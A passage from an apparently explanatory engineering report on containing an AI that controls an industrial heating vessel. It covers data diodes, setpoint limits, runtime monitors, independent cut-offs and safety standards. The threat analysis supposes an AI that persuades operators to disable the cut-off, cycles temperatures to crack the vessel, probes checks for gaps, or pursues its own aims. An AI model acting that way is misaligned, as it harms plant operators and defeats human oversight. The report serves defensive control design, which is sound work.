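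A safety island is a compromise between software partitions and physical separation. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes dedicated safety cores that supervise the main computer, detect faults and switch the vehicle to an emergency state. These cores can keep running when the main software crashes, but if they are on the same chip as the main computer, damage to that chip can disable both. For aircraft, the FAA suggests considering a "safety net" that is independent of the multi-core processor.

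*From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats sensors, actuators and power supplies as the last line of defence against physical harm, and recommends hardware safeguards that can block unsafe commands. On a robot arm, for example, a small separate controller could limit motor force regardless of the main computer's commands. Cutting the power is not always enough, because a walking robot may fall on someone and a car on a motorway still has to stop safely. The separate controller may therefore need its own sensors and some control over movement.

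### Which threats each approach can handle

A well-tested partition is enough to protect against ordinary software faults, such as the AI crashing, running forever or writing to the wrong address. A second computer adds little protection against these. A partition is also enough to protect against delays if the controlled process is slow, or if engineers have shown on the actual chip that the control task meets its deadlines under the AI's heaviest load. Otherwise, the control task should have its own processor and memory.

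Software partitions on one computer cannot protect the plant against a processor or power supply failure, but two computers can if they have separate power and the one still running can make the plant safe.

A software partition is harder to rely on when the AI is hostile or an attacker has taken control of it. The partition protects the plant only if the AI cannot exploit a flaw in the kernel, the drivers or the chip. These are complicated products that the plant's owner usually did not make, so separate hardware is safer.

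The vessel's owner could therefore reasonably run the AI and the temperature controller in partitions on one computer, and keep the cut-off on separate hardware with its own power supply. A partition failure would then breach the control boundary but not the safety boundary.

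## What should be allowed to pass between the AI and the plant?

An AI with no link of any kind to the plant cannot harm it, and cannot help to run it either. Once somebody connects the two, most of the remaining containment depends on the interface: what leaves the plant, what comes back, and who or what acts on it. The vessel's owner could choose among four designs, listed here from the least direct reach to the most:

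- The AI receives plant data over a one-way link and advises an operator.
- The AI's advice enters the plant through change management.
- The AI sends setpoints, which a conventional controller accepts within fixed limits.
- The AI commands the steam valve directly.

### One-way export and advice to a person

In the most restrictive design, data flow from the plant to the AI and nothing returns over the network. The AI shows a recommended temperature on a screen, and the operator decides whether to type it in.

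The strictest outgoing link is a data diode. A light source on the plant's side shines along an optical fibre to a detector on the AI's side. The AI's side has no light source, so it cannot transmit, whatever its software does. Owl Cyber Defense (2019), which sells these devices, explains that not even handshaking messages can travel back. Many network protocols rely on replies to confirm that data have arrived, but the plant's side of a diode never learns whether its readings got through. Designers may therefore number the messages so that the receiver can spot gaps. A diode can be fairly simple. Carrasco Velilla designed one for a university factory in Madrid around an optocoupler, a component that passes a signal across a small gap as light.

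A firewall can also enforce one-way traffic, but a technician can misconfigure it. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, recommends considering hardware controls for high-threat sites. One such control is a diode, which a configuration mistake cannot turn into a two-way link. NCSC also warns that a diode guarantees the direction of the data but does not check their content.

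Many owners will prefer a broker, an intermediary that keeps outside systems from connecting directly to the plant. In NCSC's version, the plant copies its data archive one way into a second archive on a buffer network, and outside systems query the copy. CISA also recommends audited staging buffers, holding areas where staff or software can inspect and log data before it moves to business networks.

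Both agencies want the plant to start its own connections so that it doesn't have to accept any from outside. This is good practice, but it does not make a link one-way. If the temperature controller connects to the AI's server to request the latest setpoint, the setpoint arrives in the reply, so the AI has as much influence over the plant as before.

With a true diode and a screen, the AI can do harm only through what it persuades the operator to do. If it can write free text, it could claim that the cut-off's thermometer is faulty and recommend disabling the cut-off until someone replaces the thermometer. A display that can show only a number from 70 to 90 would reduce this risk considerably.

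### Advice through change management

Change management is the procedure for making lasting changes to a plant. Somebody writes a request, engineers review it, a manager approves it, and a technician makes the change and records it. CISA suggests sending the recommendations of more passive AI systems through this procedure. It suits slow decisions, such as raising the temperature in the standard recipe from 80 to 83 °C.

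The procedure gives people time to check the AI's output. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish between AI that leaves people reasonable time to verify its output before acting on it and AI that does not. Even when there is time, they want a robust verification process, because an unnoticed error could still seriously affect safety.

At worst, the reviewers approve a bad change and it stays in force. An operator who types in a bad setpoint may spoil one batch, but a bad recipe spoils every batch until somebody finds the cause. Change management also covers things that an operator cannot normally touch, including the cut-off. Suppose the AI recommends testing the cut-off every two years instead of every year. If hidden faults develop at a steady rate λ and only a test reveals them, the average chance that the cut-off is broken when the vessel needs it is about:

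*λ × (time between tests) / 2*

Doubling the interval therefore doubles the chance, from one in 100 to one in 50. Uncontrolled overheating becomes twice as frequent, even though the AI has never sent the plant a message. The owner could reasonably refuse to consider any AI recommendation about a safety function, or at least require the reviewers to use evidence that the AI did not supply.

### Setpoints within fixed limits

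In the third design, the AI sends a new setpoint every ten minutes and no person approves it. The AI can choose any sequence of permitted values, so it can ruin a heat-sensitive batch by holding the vessel at 90 °C, or switch between 70 and 90 °C all day. With the controller settings used earlier, a jump from 70 to 90 °C gives a calculated valve opening of 40 + 5 × 20 = 140%, so the valve opens fully.

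The receiving controller can apply four simple checks:

| Check | Rule for the vessel | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Accept only 70 to 90 °C | A permitted value that is wrong for this batch |
| Rate of change | Accept a change of at most 2 °C every ten minutes | A slow climb to 90 °C |
| Freshness | Reject messages that are over 15 minutes old or repeat a serial number | A new message with a bad value |
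| Authorised origin | Accept only messages signed with the AI server's key | Anything the AI itself sends |

The rate check does the most to limit deliberate cycling. It makes a full swing from 70 to 90 °C and back take 200 minutes, so the AI can complete only two in an eight-hour shift. Without the check, the AI could request up to 24.

Messages need to be fresh because one that was safe when sent can be harmful later. An attacker might record yesterday's 90 °C setpoint and replay it today, or a network fault might delay a message until the batch has changed. Relative requests are particularly risky. If the AI asks for "5 degrees more" at 78 °C and the network delivers the request twice, the controller raises the setpoint to 88 °C instead of 83 °C. An absolute setpoint of 83 °C has the same effect whether it arrives once or twice.

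The origin check keeps other people from impersonating the AI. It is no protection against the AI itself, which holds the right key.

The process industry has a more elaborate version of this design. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in chemical and similar plants, has published an architecture in which data leave through a diode and requests return through a series of checks called "verification of request". Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes the purpose as making the return of recommendations highly automated without endangering the plant. The requester receives feedback on what happened to its request, but this feedback reveals nothing about the plant's internal systems.

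*An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System* (Zhao, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built on one industrial computer. It checks who sent a request, whether that sender may make it, whether the request is complete, and whether it matches a change the owner has defined in advance. An accepted request waits in a priority queue until the plant is ready, which can include having key staff present. The system then calculates the value it would write and checks that value against the permitted range. In a laboratory, it accepted a valid request to run a stirring motor at 700 revolutions per minute and correctly handled seven faulty cases, including an unauthorised user and a value outside the range.

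These tests show that the checks work as designed, but eight cases that operators triggered by hand provide little evidence of how the checks would perform against an AI that searches for gaps. Zhao and colleagues print a sample valid request that the server recorded receiving more than 13 minutes after its timestamp. That delay hardly matters for a laboratory motor, but the vessel's AI would already have sent a newer setpoint by then. Their design also lets an optimiser run on the same computer as the checks, and exempts it from the origin check because it counts as trusted. An AI used as the optimiser would share hardware with the software meant to restrain it.

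Checking the plant's state can catch requests that a fixed range would miss. *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) uses a water tank as an example. An outside application may only ask to open or close the inlet valve, and the receiving side refuses to close it if the water is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum levels. The vessel's controller could similarly refuse any request for a temperature above 80 °C unless the stirrer is running.

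Each added check means more software that reads outside messages and can have flaws. NCSC regards it as bad design to fit one diode in each direction and then rely on software on the trusted side to process whatever arrives. For the strongest kind of two-way link, it expects hardware to verify at least the structure of incoming data. These are good reasons to keep messages very simple. The vessel needs only 21 whole-degree setpoints, so each message could be a single byte checked by a small circuit. Zhao and colleagues' system, by contrast, has to interpret structured text with names, descriptions and parameters.

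### Direct commands to the valve

If the AI directly controls the steam valve, it can open the valve fully at any moment. A range check helps little, because every opening from 0 to 100% is right in some circumstances. If full steam heats the vessel by 2 °C a minute, the temperature rises from 80 to 110 °C in 15 minutes, and unless an operator intervenes, only the cut-off stops it from rising further.

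The AI can also do this repeatedly. If it brought the vessel to 110 °C twice a day and the staff kept restarting it, a cut-off that fails on one demand in a hundred would fail after about 50 days on average. With the setpoint interface, the AI could not get the vessel that hot unless the temperature controller also malfunctioned.

CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. When an AI changes the control logic itself, CISA recommends using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or other triggers to bring a person in. The three nuclear regulators say that when there is no time to verify an AI's output, either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must limit the damage.

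### Six numbers in, a reboot out

Judging an interface by how little data it carries can mislead. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, September 2026) describes a security agent that shows why. Le and Stadler trained it to defend a small emulated industrial network with three supervisory computers and two controllers that each ran a water tank.

Every 30 seconds the agent receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the network's segments, one for each supervisory computer and one for each controller. It receives no water level readings. It then chooses one of seven actions: do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its address and login credentials, which should expel an intruder but can interrupt operations.

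Choosing among seven actions takes less than three bits of information, but one of those actions restarts the whole control system. The vessel's AI has far less power, even though it sends more information each time it picks one of 21 temperatures.

Le and Stadler trained the agent with penalties of 10 points per period for a tampered tank process and 3 points for resetting it. With those penalties, a reset is worthwhile within one period once the chance of tampering exceeds 30%. At that threshold, seven resets in ten would interrupt a healthy process. The penalty for a reset is the same whatever the tank is doing. Rebooting the vessel's temperature controller between batches would be a nuisance, but doing it during a reaction that needs steady cooling could be dangerous. Le and Stadler say they have not yet considered operational safety and plan to do so.

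The agent's best version defended against three types of attacker almost as well as a version that could see the attacker's progress directly. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that this best version relies on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real intruder may behave differently, and one who learned which traffic patterns trigger a reset might be able to make the agent do the damage.

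A plant owner could easily install such an agent as a security product and never list it as the AI controller it is. NCSC's rule would exclude it, since NCSC wants monitoring and analytics systems to be able to observe the plant but not command it. A version that alerted an operator, who then decided whether to do the reset, would comply.

### The December 2025 guidance

The most detailed official advice on these choices is the guidance that CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published on 3 December 2025. Their partners were the NSA, the FBI and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The first step in the guidance is for owners to consider whether an established technology would do instead of AI.

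For owners who go ahead, the agencies prefer designs that push the necessary data or summaries out of the plant without giving the AI persistent inbound access. NSA (2025) summarises this as sending data to a separate AI system "where appropriate". The agencies also advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay. They want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control at thresholds set in advance.

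They are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies also place typical uses of AI on the Purdue levels:

| Level | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Supplying data to train models or identify deviations |
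| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Improving workflows, detecting threats and analysing exported plant data, including with language models and AI agents |

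At levels 2 and 3, every listed use produces information for a person. The only uses that resemble automatic control are at level 1, inside the controllers. An AI that sends setpoints from level 2 or 3, as the vessel's AI might, goes beyond the agencies' examples, though the agencies do not forbid this.

Several smaller recommendations also affect the interface. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so owners should ask suppliers whether the AI can run on site and insist on being able to switch it off. Logs should identify the AI separately from users and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an investigator might be unable to tell whether the AI or an operator chose 90 °C.

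The guidance is voluntary. NCSC likewise describes its connectivity principles as goals, not minimum standards. Neither document prohibits an owner from letting an AI command the steam valve directly, although a sector's own regulations may be stricter.

### What a tighter interface costs

People usually add the longest delays. If the vessel's operator spends two minutes considering each of the 48 recommendations in a shift, the reviews take 96 minutes. Change management is slower. If the plant approves one change a week, the AI produces 1,008 recommendations for each one that takes effect. At that rate, the AI is useful only for decisions that stay valid for weeks.

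*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that, from 2016, recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Google gave up this advisory design because operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In the later version, the AI reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends its chosen actions from the cloud to a local control system, which checks them against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can return to conventional rules at any time.

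Fixed limits cost money whenever the best action lies outside them. If a batch would ideally run at 88 °C, the owner caps the setpoint at 85 °C, and each missing degree adds $100 in processing time, the cap costs $300. If every batch loses that $300 and a spoiled batch costs $30,000, the cap is worthwhile only if it saves more than one batch in a hundred. A rate limit has a similar cost because it delays adjustments. When a cold delivery of ingredients requires a 10 °C increase, the full increase takes 50 minutes.

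For some processes, allowing the AI to send only setpoints removes the whole benefit of using it. In Bye's chemical-industry case, the PID controller could not hold the tank's level, so better setpoints would not have helped.

Google accepted a narrower operating range for its cooling AI, knowing this would reduce the savings. Gamble and Gao do not say by how much, but the AI still improved cooling efficiency by about 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, as it gathered more training data. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which would also let a wider range of mistakes through the local system.

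## What stops a harmful command that the AI is allowed to send?

Putting the AI and the temperature controller on separate hardware does not stop the AI from sending a harmful setpoint. Suppose somebody has loaded ingredients that start to give off their own heat at 88 °C, and the AI sends a setpoint of 90 °C. The message has a valid signature and a permitted value, so the controller applies it. The plant also needs a mechanism that monitors how the AI's commands affect the vessel and can overrule them.

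### With and without a cut-off

Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways to add such a mechanism to a plant that already has conventional control. In both, the AI moves the steam valve in place of the old temperature controller, which stays connected as a fallback. In every control cycle, a monitor reads the state of the vessel and selects which of the two controls the valve.

In the design with a cut-off, an independent safety function can override both the AI and the monitor, so the monitor only has to protect production by stopping the AI from tripping the cut-off too often. Because safety does not depend on the AI, Winther and Fredriksen would even let it keep learning while it runs.

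That freedom requires the owner to keep counting how often the AI trips the cut-off, because an AI that keeps learning might trip it once a decade at first and once a month later. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), which reprints a 2003 international guide to safety systems in process plants, tells owners to review how often the plant's safety functions are needed. It also warns that uncontrolled changes to the ordinary control system can increase that frequency, and a learning AI changes all the time.

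In the design without a cut-off, the monitor and the old controller must keep the vessel safe between them, and the owner has to prove three claims:

- The monitor detects that the vessel has left its defined bounds, and hands control to the old controller, before the vessel becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can then keep the vessel out of an unsafe state.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old controller to fail at this.

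For detection and recovery, Winther and Fredriksen point to existing mathematics such as control barrier functions. A simple one for the vessel limits how fast the temperature *T* may rise as it approaches the dangerous temperature:

*dT/dt ≤ α(T_max − T)*

If the vessel becomes dangerous at 130 °C and α is 0.1 per minute, it may heat by at most 4 °C a minute at 90 °C and 1 °C a minute at 120 °C. A vessel kept within this limit would never reach 130 °C. But a real vessel keeps heating for a while after the valve closes, so the monitor needs an extra allowance for delay.

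The old controller may have run the plant well for twenty years, but mostly in steady operation. In its new role it takes over only when the vessel is already in trouble, so its record doesn't guarantee that it can recover. If it is a PID controller, its term for accumulated error can also keep growing while the AI is in charge. For example, if the AI has held the vessel 5 °C below the old controller's setpoint all night, that term may open the steam valve fully just as the controller takes over. Engineers can prevent this by making the idle controller track the real valve position, but they have to remember to set this up.

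Winther and Fredriksen consider the claim about interference familiar, if not trivial, since engineers regularly prove the same thing about safety functions. Separate hardware helps most with this claim. But the monitor is still connected to both the AI and the old controller, so if the monitor stops working, the old controller should have control.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aircraft engineers call this approach runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is an industry standard for it, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It describes how to surround an untrusted function, such as an AI autopilot, with four parts that engineers can assure: a monitor, a fallback, a switch that only the monitor controls, and an "input manager" that checks the incoming data.

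Winther and Fredriksen's designs have no separate part for checking data. If the monitor relies on a stuck thermometer, the AI will stay in control while the vessel overheats. The input manager checks for readings that are impossible or contradict each other. For example, if the steam valve has been fully open for ten minutes and the temperature reading hasn't changed, the thermometer or the valve is probably broken.

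ASTM also requires two limits. The monitor hands control to the fallback at the inner limit, and the fallback has to recover the system before it crosses the outer one. Crossing the outer limit means the whole arrangement has failed. ASTM allows the monitor to check the state of the aircraft, the AI's commands, or both. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor checks the state of the plant.

The designer must also work out where this protection applies:

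*protected conditions = (conditions some monitor covers) ∩ (conditions some fallback covers)*

Suppose the vessel's monitor works for batches of 500 to 2,000 litres, but the old controller can rescue only batches of up to 1,500 litres. The AI may then run only batches of 500 to 1,500 litres. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, their account of the standard's revision, that a designer has to fill any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there. Runtime assurance shifts the burden of proof from the AI to the simpler monitor, switch and fallback, but according to the paper, these parts need the same level of assurance that the AI's job would have required.

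### When the monitor has to act

Suppose the vessel holds a small batch, which full steam heats at 4 °C a minute. Handing over to the old controller and closing the valve takes one minute. The hot metal and the steam left in the jacket then go on heating the batch for three more minutes, in the worst case at the same rate. The temperature rises by:

*4 °C per minute × (1 + 3) minutes = 16 °C*

The monitor must therefore act at least 16 °C below the dangerous temperature. If that temperature is 130 °C, it must act by 114 °C. In the design with a cut-off, the monitor must keep the vessel below 110 °C, so it must act by 94 °C, only 4 °C above the vessel's normal maximum of 90 °C.

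The cut-off needs a similar margin. If it closes its valve at 110 °C, the batch heats for three more minutes and reaches 122 °C, which leaves 8 °C for a slow valve or an inaccurate thermometer. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide requires a trip limit to be above the normal operating range and below the hazard, with an allowance for response time and measurement error.

A monitor that reads the thermometer only once a minute may respond up to another minute late, and the temperature can change by another 4 °C in that time. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

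An owner might prefer the monitor to sound an alarm and let an operator take over. If the operator needs five minutes, the margin doubles to 32 °C. To keep the cut-off from tripping needlessly, the alarm would then have to sound at 78 °C, when the vessel is running normally. Operators also miss alarms. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best.

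Winther and Fredriksen therefore make the design without a cut-off depend on the speed of the process. If a reaction heated the vessel at 40 °C a minute, the same four minutes would require a margin of 160 °C, and no monitor could act in time.

### What independence is worth

The cut-off earlier in the vessel's story failed on one demand in a hundred. Suppose the owner buys a better one that fails on one in 1,000, and that the AI, despite its monitor, pushes the vessel to 110 °C once every two years, or 0.5 times a year. If the cut-off's failures have nothing to do with the AI, the vessel overheats dangerously at a rate of:

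*0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years*

Now suppose that 5% of the AI's demands also disable the cut-off, perhaps because the two share a power supply that the AI's computer sometimes overloads. The rate becomes:

*0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0255 times a year, or once in 39 years*

As in the earlier shared-computer example, a more reliable cut-off would barely help. To get back to once in 1,000 years, the owner has to reduce shared failures from 5% of demands to 0.1%. By the statistical rule used earlier for testing, confirming such a small share would take about 3,000 demands without a shared failure, or 6,000 years at one demand every two years. The owner therefore has to base the argument for independence on the design.

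The calculation also assumes that demands are rare. HSE treats a safety function as "low demand" only if the plant needs it no more than once a year. Above that rate, engineers measure its dangerous failures per hour instead of per demand, so the owner's figure is no longer valid if the AI trips the cut-off every month.

Installing two identical cut-offs does not solve the problem, because both could fail through the same faulty specification, maintenance error or lightning strike. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide gives the example of a safety system that reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300, and says it is incorrect to infer that two of them would reduce it by a factor of more than ten million. It suggests pairing the system with a much simpler one, made of a switch and a relay, that reduces risk by a factor of about 130. Multiplying the two factors gives about 430,000, though the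 guide says the real figure is likely to be somewhat lower.

### What has to be separate

The figure of once in 2,000 years holds only if the cut-off and the AI's side of the plant share nothing that could both cause overheating and keep the cut-off from stopping it.

| Part | What can happen if they share it | Arrangement for the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A thermometer that reads too low keeps the steam on and hides the overheating from the cut-off | A second thermometer in its own fitting |
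| Logic | One crash or faulty update stops both | A separate small controller, or relays |
| Final actuators | A steam valve jams open, and the cut-off has no other way to stop the steam | A second steam valve that only the cut-off operates |
| Power | A voltage surge damages both | A separate supply, and a valve that springs shut when power fails |
| Maintenance access | One login or one mistaken procedure changes both | A separate workstation, account and procedure |

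The Bureau of Indian Standards guide adds wiring to this list. It also warns that instruments from different manufacturers may still fail together if they connect to the process in the same way. For example, two pressure gauges of different makes will both give false readings if sludge blocks both connections.

The guide allows a safety sensor to send a copy of its signal to the control system through an isolator, a device that stops faults from travelling back. This can improve safety, because software can compare the two thermometers' readings and raise an alarm when they differ.

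Using different technology on each side doesn't help if technicians reassemble the cut-off wrongly. The guide notes that identical equipment can reduce maintenance errors, especially if the alternative is a product that the plant's staff have never used.

Maintenance access is the easiest item to overlook, because modern products encourage sharing it. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes how control and safety systems have become more integrated. In the oldest designs, each system had its own workstation, network and logic, often from different suppliers. Vendors then added a data link between the two, then a shared network, then a single engineering workstation for both. In the most integrated products, one controller runs both functions. In 2017 there were still few of these, but designs with a shared network were becoming more common.

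The association says that a shared workstation would normally have access protection to prevent "inadvertent" changes to the safety system. That protects the cut-off from an engineer's mistakes, but it may not stop an AI that has the engineer's password, or an intruder like the ones who reached a plant's safety controllers in 2017.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. Neither requires an air gap.

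IEC 61508 allows an owner to treat a control system as an ordinary one, outside the rules for safety systems, on four conditions. Omron's *Do control systems that place demands on a safety related system*, a support page from an automation supplier that reproduces IEC text, summarises them. The owner must:

- assume that the control system fails dangerously more often than once in 100,000 hours;
- demonstrate that it achieves the failure rate assumed;
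- determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes;
- keep it separate and independent from every safety-related system.

An AI that controls the vessel could meet these conditions. Assuming half a dangerous failure a year is pessimistic enough, because that is about 5.7 in 100,000 hours. Showing that the AI meets this rate takes about six failure-free years, or one year on six identical vessels. An engineer can list what the AI might do to a single steam valve (open it, close it, leave it where it is or keep moving it), even though nobody can list everything that might go wrong inside the AI. If the AI could control fifty valves, the list of dangerous combinations would be very long.

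IEC 61511 is less strict about separation than its reputation suggests. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, explains the current wording in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. The safety system must be separate from and independent of the ordinary control system, but only "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised" (SIS is the standard's term for a safety system built from instruments). Marszal calls this qualification backpedalling. The two systems may also exchange information if this does not compromise safety.

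The rules are stricter for anything that runs inside the safety system. An AI there would have to meet the highest level required of any safety function it could interfere with, as on the shared computers described earlier. An owner could also qualify the whole control system as a safety system, but Marszal says this generally makes a plant impossible to run because every setpoint change then needs formal approval. That would include the 144 changes the vessel's AI makes each day.

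IEC 61511 can also limit how much risk reduction an owner can claim for the design without a cut-off. Kenexis reports that the limit is tenfold for protection inside the ordinary control system. If the monitor and the old controller are part of that system, the owner can claim at most a reduction from 0.5 dangerous events a year to 0.05, or one in 20 years. To claim more, the owner has to build both the monitor and the controller to the safety standard.

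Even the tenfold claim may fail. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide makes the claim depend on how independent the protection is from the cause of the trouble, and its example uses a separate sensor, controller and valve. Winther and Fredriksen's fallback uses the same steam valve as the AI, so if that valve jams open, switching controllers does not help. Winther and Fredriksen call this design viable in many situations, but it is harder to justify than that suggests for a process plant that follows IEC 61511. It is easiest to justify where the old controller already meets the standard and the owner adds a second valve, which is close to adding a cut-off.

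### Needless trips and wasted decisions

Critics complain that monitors interfere too often. For example, if a vessel normally runs at up to 90 °C, a monitor that acts at 94 °C will sometimes take control from an AI that has done nothing wrong.

One remedy is to make the threshold depend on how fast the temperature is rising. Since heating continues for four minutes after the monitor acts, it could hand over whenever:

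*T + 4 × (dT/dt) ≥ 110*

A vessel heating at 4 °C a minute would still trigger the handover at 94 °C, but one heating at 0.5 °C a minute could reach 108 °C before triggering it. But if the temperature is steady at 100 °C and the AI suddenly opens the valve fully, the monitor reacts too late to keep the vessel below 110 °C. A cut-off would limit the loss to one batch. Without one, the owner should keep the fixed 16 °C margin below the dangerous temperature. ASTM warns that thresholds that change during operation may be imprecise and need an additional margin.

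Control can also pass rapidly back and forth between the AI and the old controller, a nuisance called chattering. The old controller cools the vessel to 93 °C, the monitor returns control to the AI, and the AI heats the vessel to 94 °C again. To prevent this, the monitor could wait until the vessel has stayed below 88 °C for twenty minutes before it returns control. HSE advises against resetting the cut-off itself automatically unless the owner can justify it, so a person should normally investigate before the steam comes back on.

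A monitor can also reject decisions that are better than the old controller's. Suppose a batch arrives at 60 °C. The AI opens the valve fully for two minutes, which heats the batch to 68 °C, then closes it and lets the remaining heat bring the batch to exactly 80 °C. A monitor that checks the AI's commands and permits no opening above 70% would block this. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor would allow it because it checks the temperature instead, which never comes near a limit. They describe this as giving the AI the most freedom, since the monitor intervenes at the last possible moment. This method needs a slow process. In a fast one, the monitor has to check commands before they take effect, and it will reject some good ones.

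Even a well-designed monitor causes some loss of performance. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a self-driving car may have to avoid a manoeuvre that is both safe and optimal because it would set off the emergency braking. They therefore want engineers to design the layers together, while keeping them different enough to fail separately. These aims conflict, and the vessel's owner faces a mild version of the problem. The AI needs access to the cut-off temperature, 110 °C, but should have no way to change it.

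### Plants that cannot simply stop

Shutting off the steam makes most batches safe, but an aircraft at 10,000 metres can't be made safe by shutting it down. A monitor that only switches off the aircraft's AI would cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

Runtime assurance keeps a system operating safely instead of stopping it. ASTM's example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which treats the human pilot as the untrusted part. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The system handles only this hazard, for a short time, and never has to land the aircraft or choose a route.

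An AI that has failed permanently is harder to deal with, because the fallback may have to fly for hours. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a small aircraft with a machine-learning autopilot and two backups. A conventional recovery function takes over if the AI misbehaves, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. This is a credible solution for an aircraft with a pilot. Without a pilot, the recovery function must be able to complete the flight, and the designer must assure it as thoroughly as any other autopilot.

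A third approach is to operate the system only where stopping it is acceptable. In a German Aerospace Center project that Nagarajan and colleagues cover, a cargo drone flies over unpopulated areas, and the safety system terminates the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. This may destroy the drone, but it keeps it away from people.

Some chemical plants resemble aircraft in this way. Shutting off the steam may not be enough for the ingredients that give off their own heat at 88 °C, and the vessel may need emergency cooling or a chemical that stops the reaction. HSE warns that these active measures depend heavily on utilities such as electricity, and counts those utilities as part of the protection. A cooling pump needs a backup supply to run during a power cut, unlike a steam valve, which a spring can close.

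The approach fails if only the AI can control the plant. A PID fallback would not help with the chemical-industry tank mentioned earlier, because only the AI could hold its level. The monitor could still close the tank's inlet if the rest of the plant can tolerate that. Otherwise, the owner has to assure the safety of the AI itself or not use it.

### Dangers that are hard to put into numbers

In practice, the dangerous temperature may depend on the ingredients, so a monitor may not be able to rely on a single limit such as 130 °C. If the AI chooses the recipe and the monitor looks up its limit from that choice, a wrong choice gives the monitor the wrong limit. The owner could have an operator enter the recipe into the monitor separately, or always use the limit for the most sensitive recipe and accept slower production.

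Sometimes no suitable limit exists. Suppose a recipe becomes dangerous at 105 °C, the thermometer may be wrong by 2 °C, and the monitor needs a further 16 °C margin for continued heating. The monitor would have to act by 87 °C, but the vessel normally runs at up to 90 °C. Better software cannot close that gap, but a narrower steam pipe could. If the pipe halved the heating rate to 2 °C a minute, the margin would fall to 8 °C and the monitor could wait until 95 °C.

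Traffic is much harder to describe with limits. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that cars could use radar or lidar and simple rules to avoid collisions, and follow a cable buried in the road to keep to their lanes. This might work on a bus route, but few roads have such a cable. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, which is a lot for a simple guard to cover. They also give the opposing view that a last-second guard doesn't need to determine what led to an impending crash, because it can do little except brake or swerve.

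That reply is reasonable for collisions, but cars can also do harm without colliding with anything. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. If a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine, a guard that checks only for imminent collisions will not detect a problem.

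## Which harms does separation leave untouched?

Separate hardware on its own leaves five of the eight threats in the table below untouched. The table compares it with two other measures for the vessel. One is a restricted interface that lets the AI send only a setpoint from 70 to 90 °C. The other is an independent safety function, the cut-off at 110 °C. "Stopped" means the measure, if it works as intended, keeps the threat from harming the plant. "Reduced" means harm becomes smaller or less likely, and "untouched" means the measure makes no real difference.

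| Threat | Separate hardware | Restricted interface | Independent safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or hardware fault of the AI | Stopped | Untouched | Reduced |
| Takeover of the AI's computer | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Wrong command outside limits | Untouched | Stopped | Reduced |
| Harmful command within limits | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced |
| False or poisoned sensor data | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced |
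| Bad advice followed by a person | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced |
| Loss of the AI service | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced |
| A model that pursues aims of its own | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |

The first row covers only faults that spread from the AI to other equipment. If a crash also leaves the vessel without new setpoints, that counts as loss of the AI service. Every entry in the last column is "reduced" because the cut-off prevents overheating by steam, whatever the cause, but not a spoiled batch or a cracked vessel.

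### Damage within the limits

Suppose the AI finds that it can save money by heating the vessel when energy is cheap and letting it cool when energy is expensive. Metal expands as it warms and contracts as it cools, and enough repetitions can crack it. Engineers often estimate this kind of wear with Miner's rule:

*D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …*

Here *n₁* is the number of temperature swings of one size that the vessel has been through, and *N₁* is the number of that size that would crack it. The other terms cover swings of other sizes in the same way. The vessel is likely to crack when *D* reaches 1.

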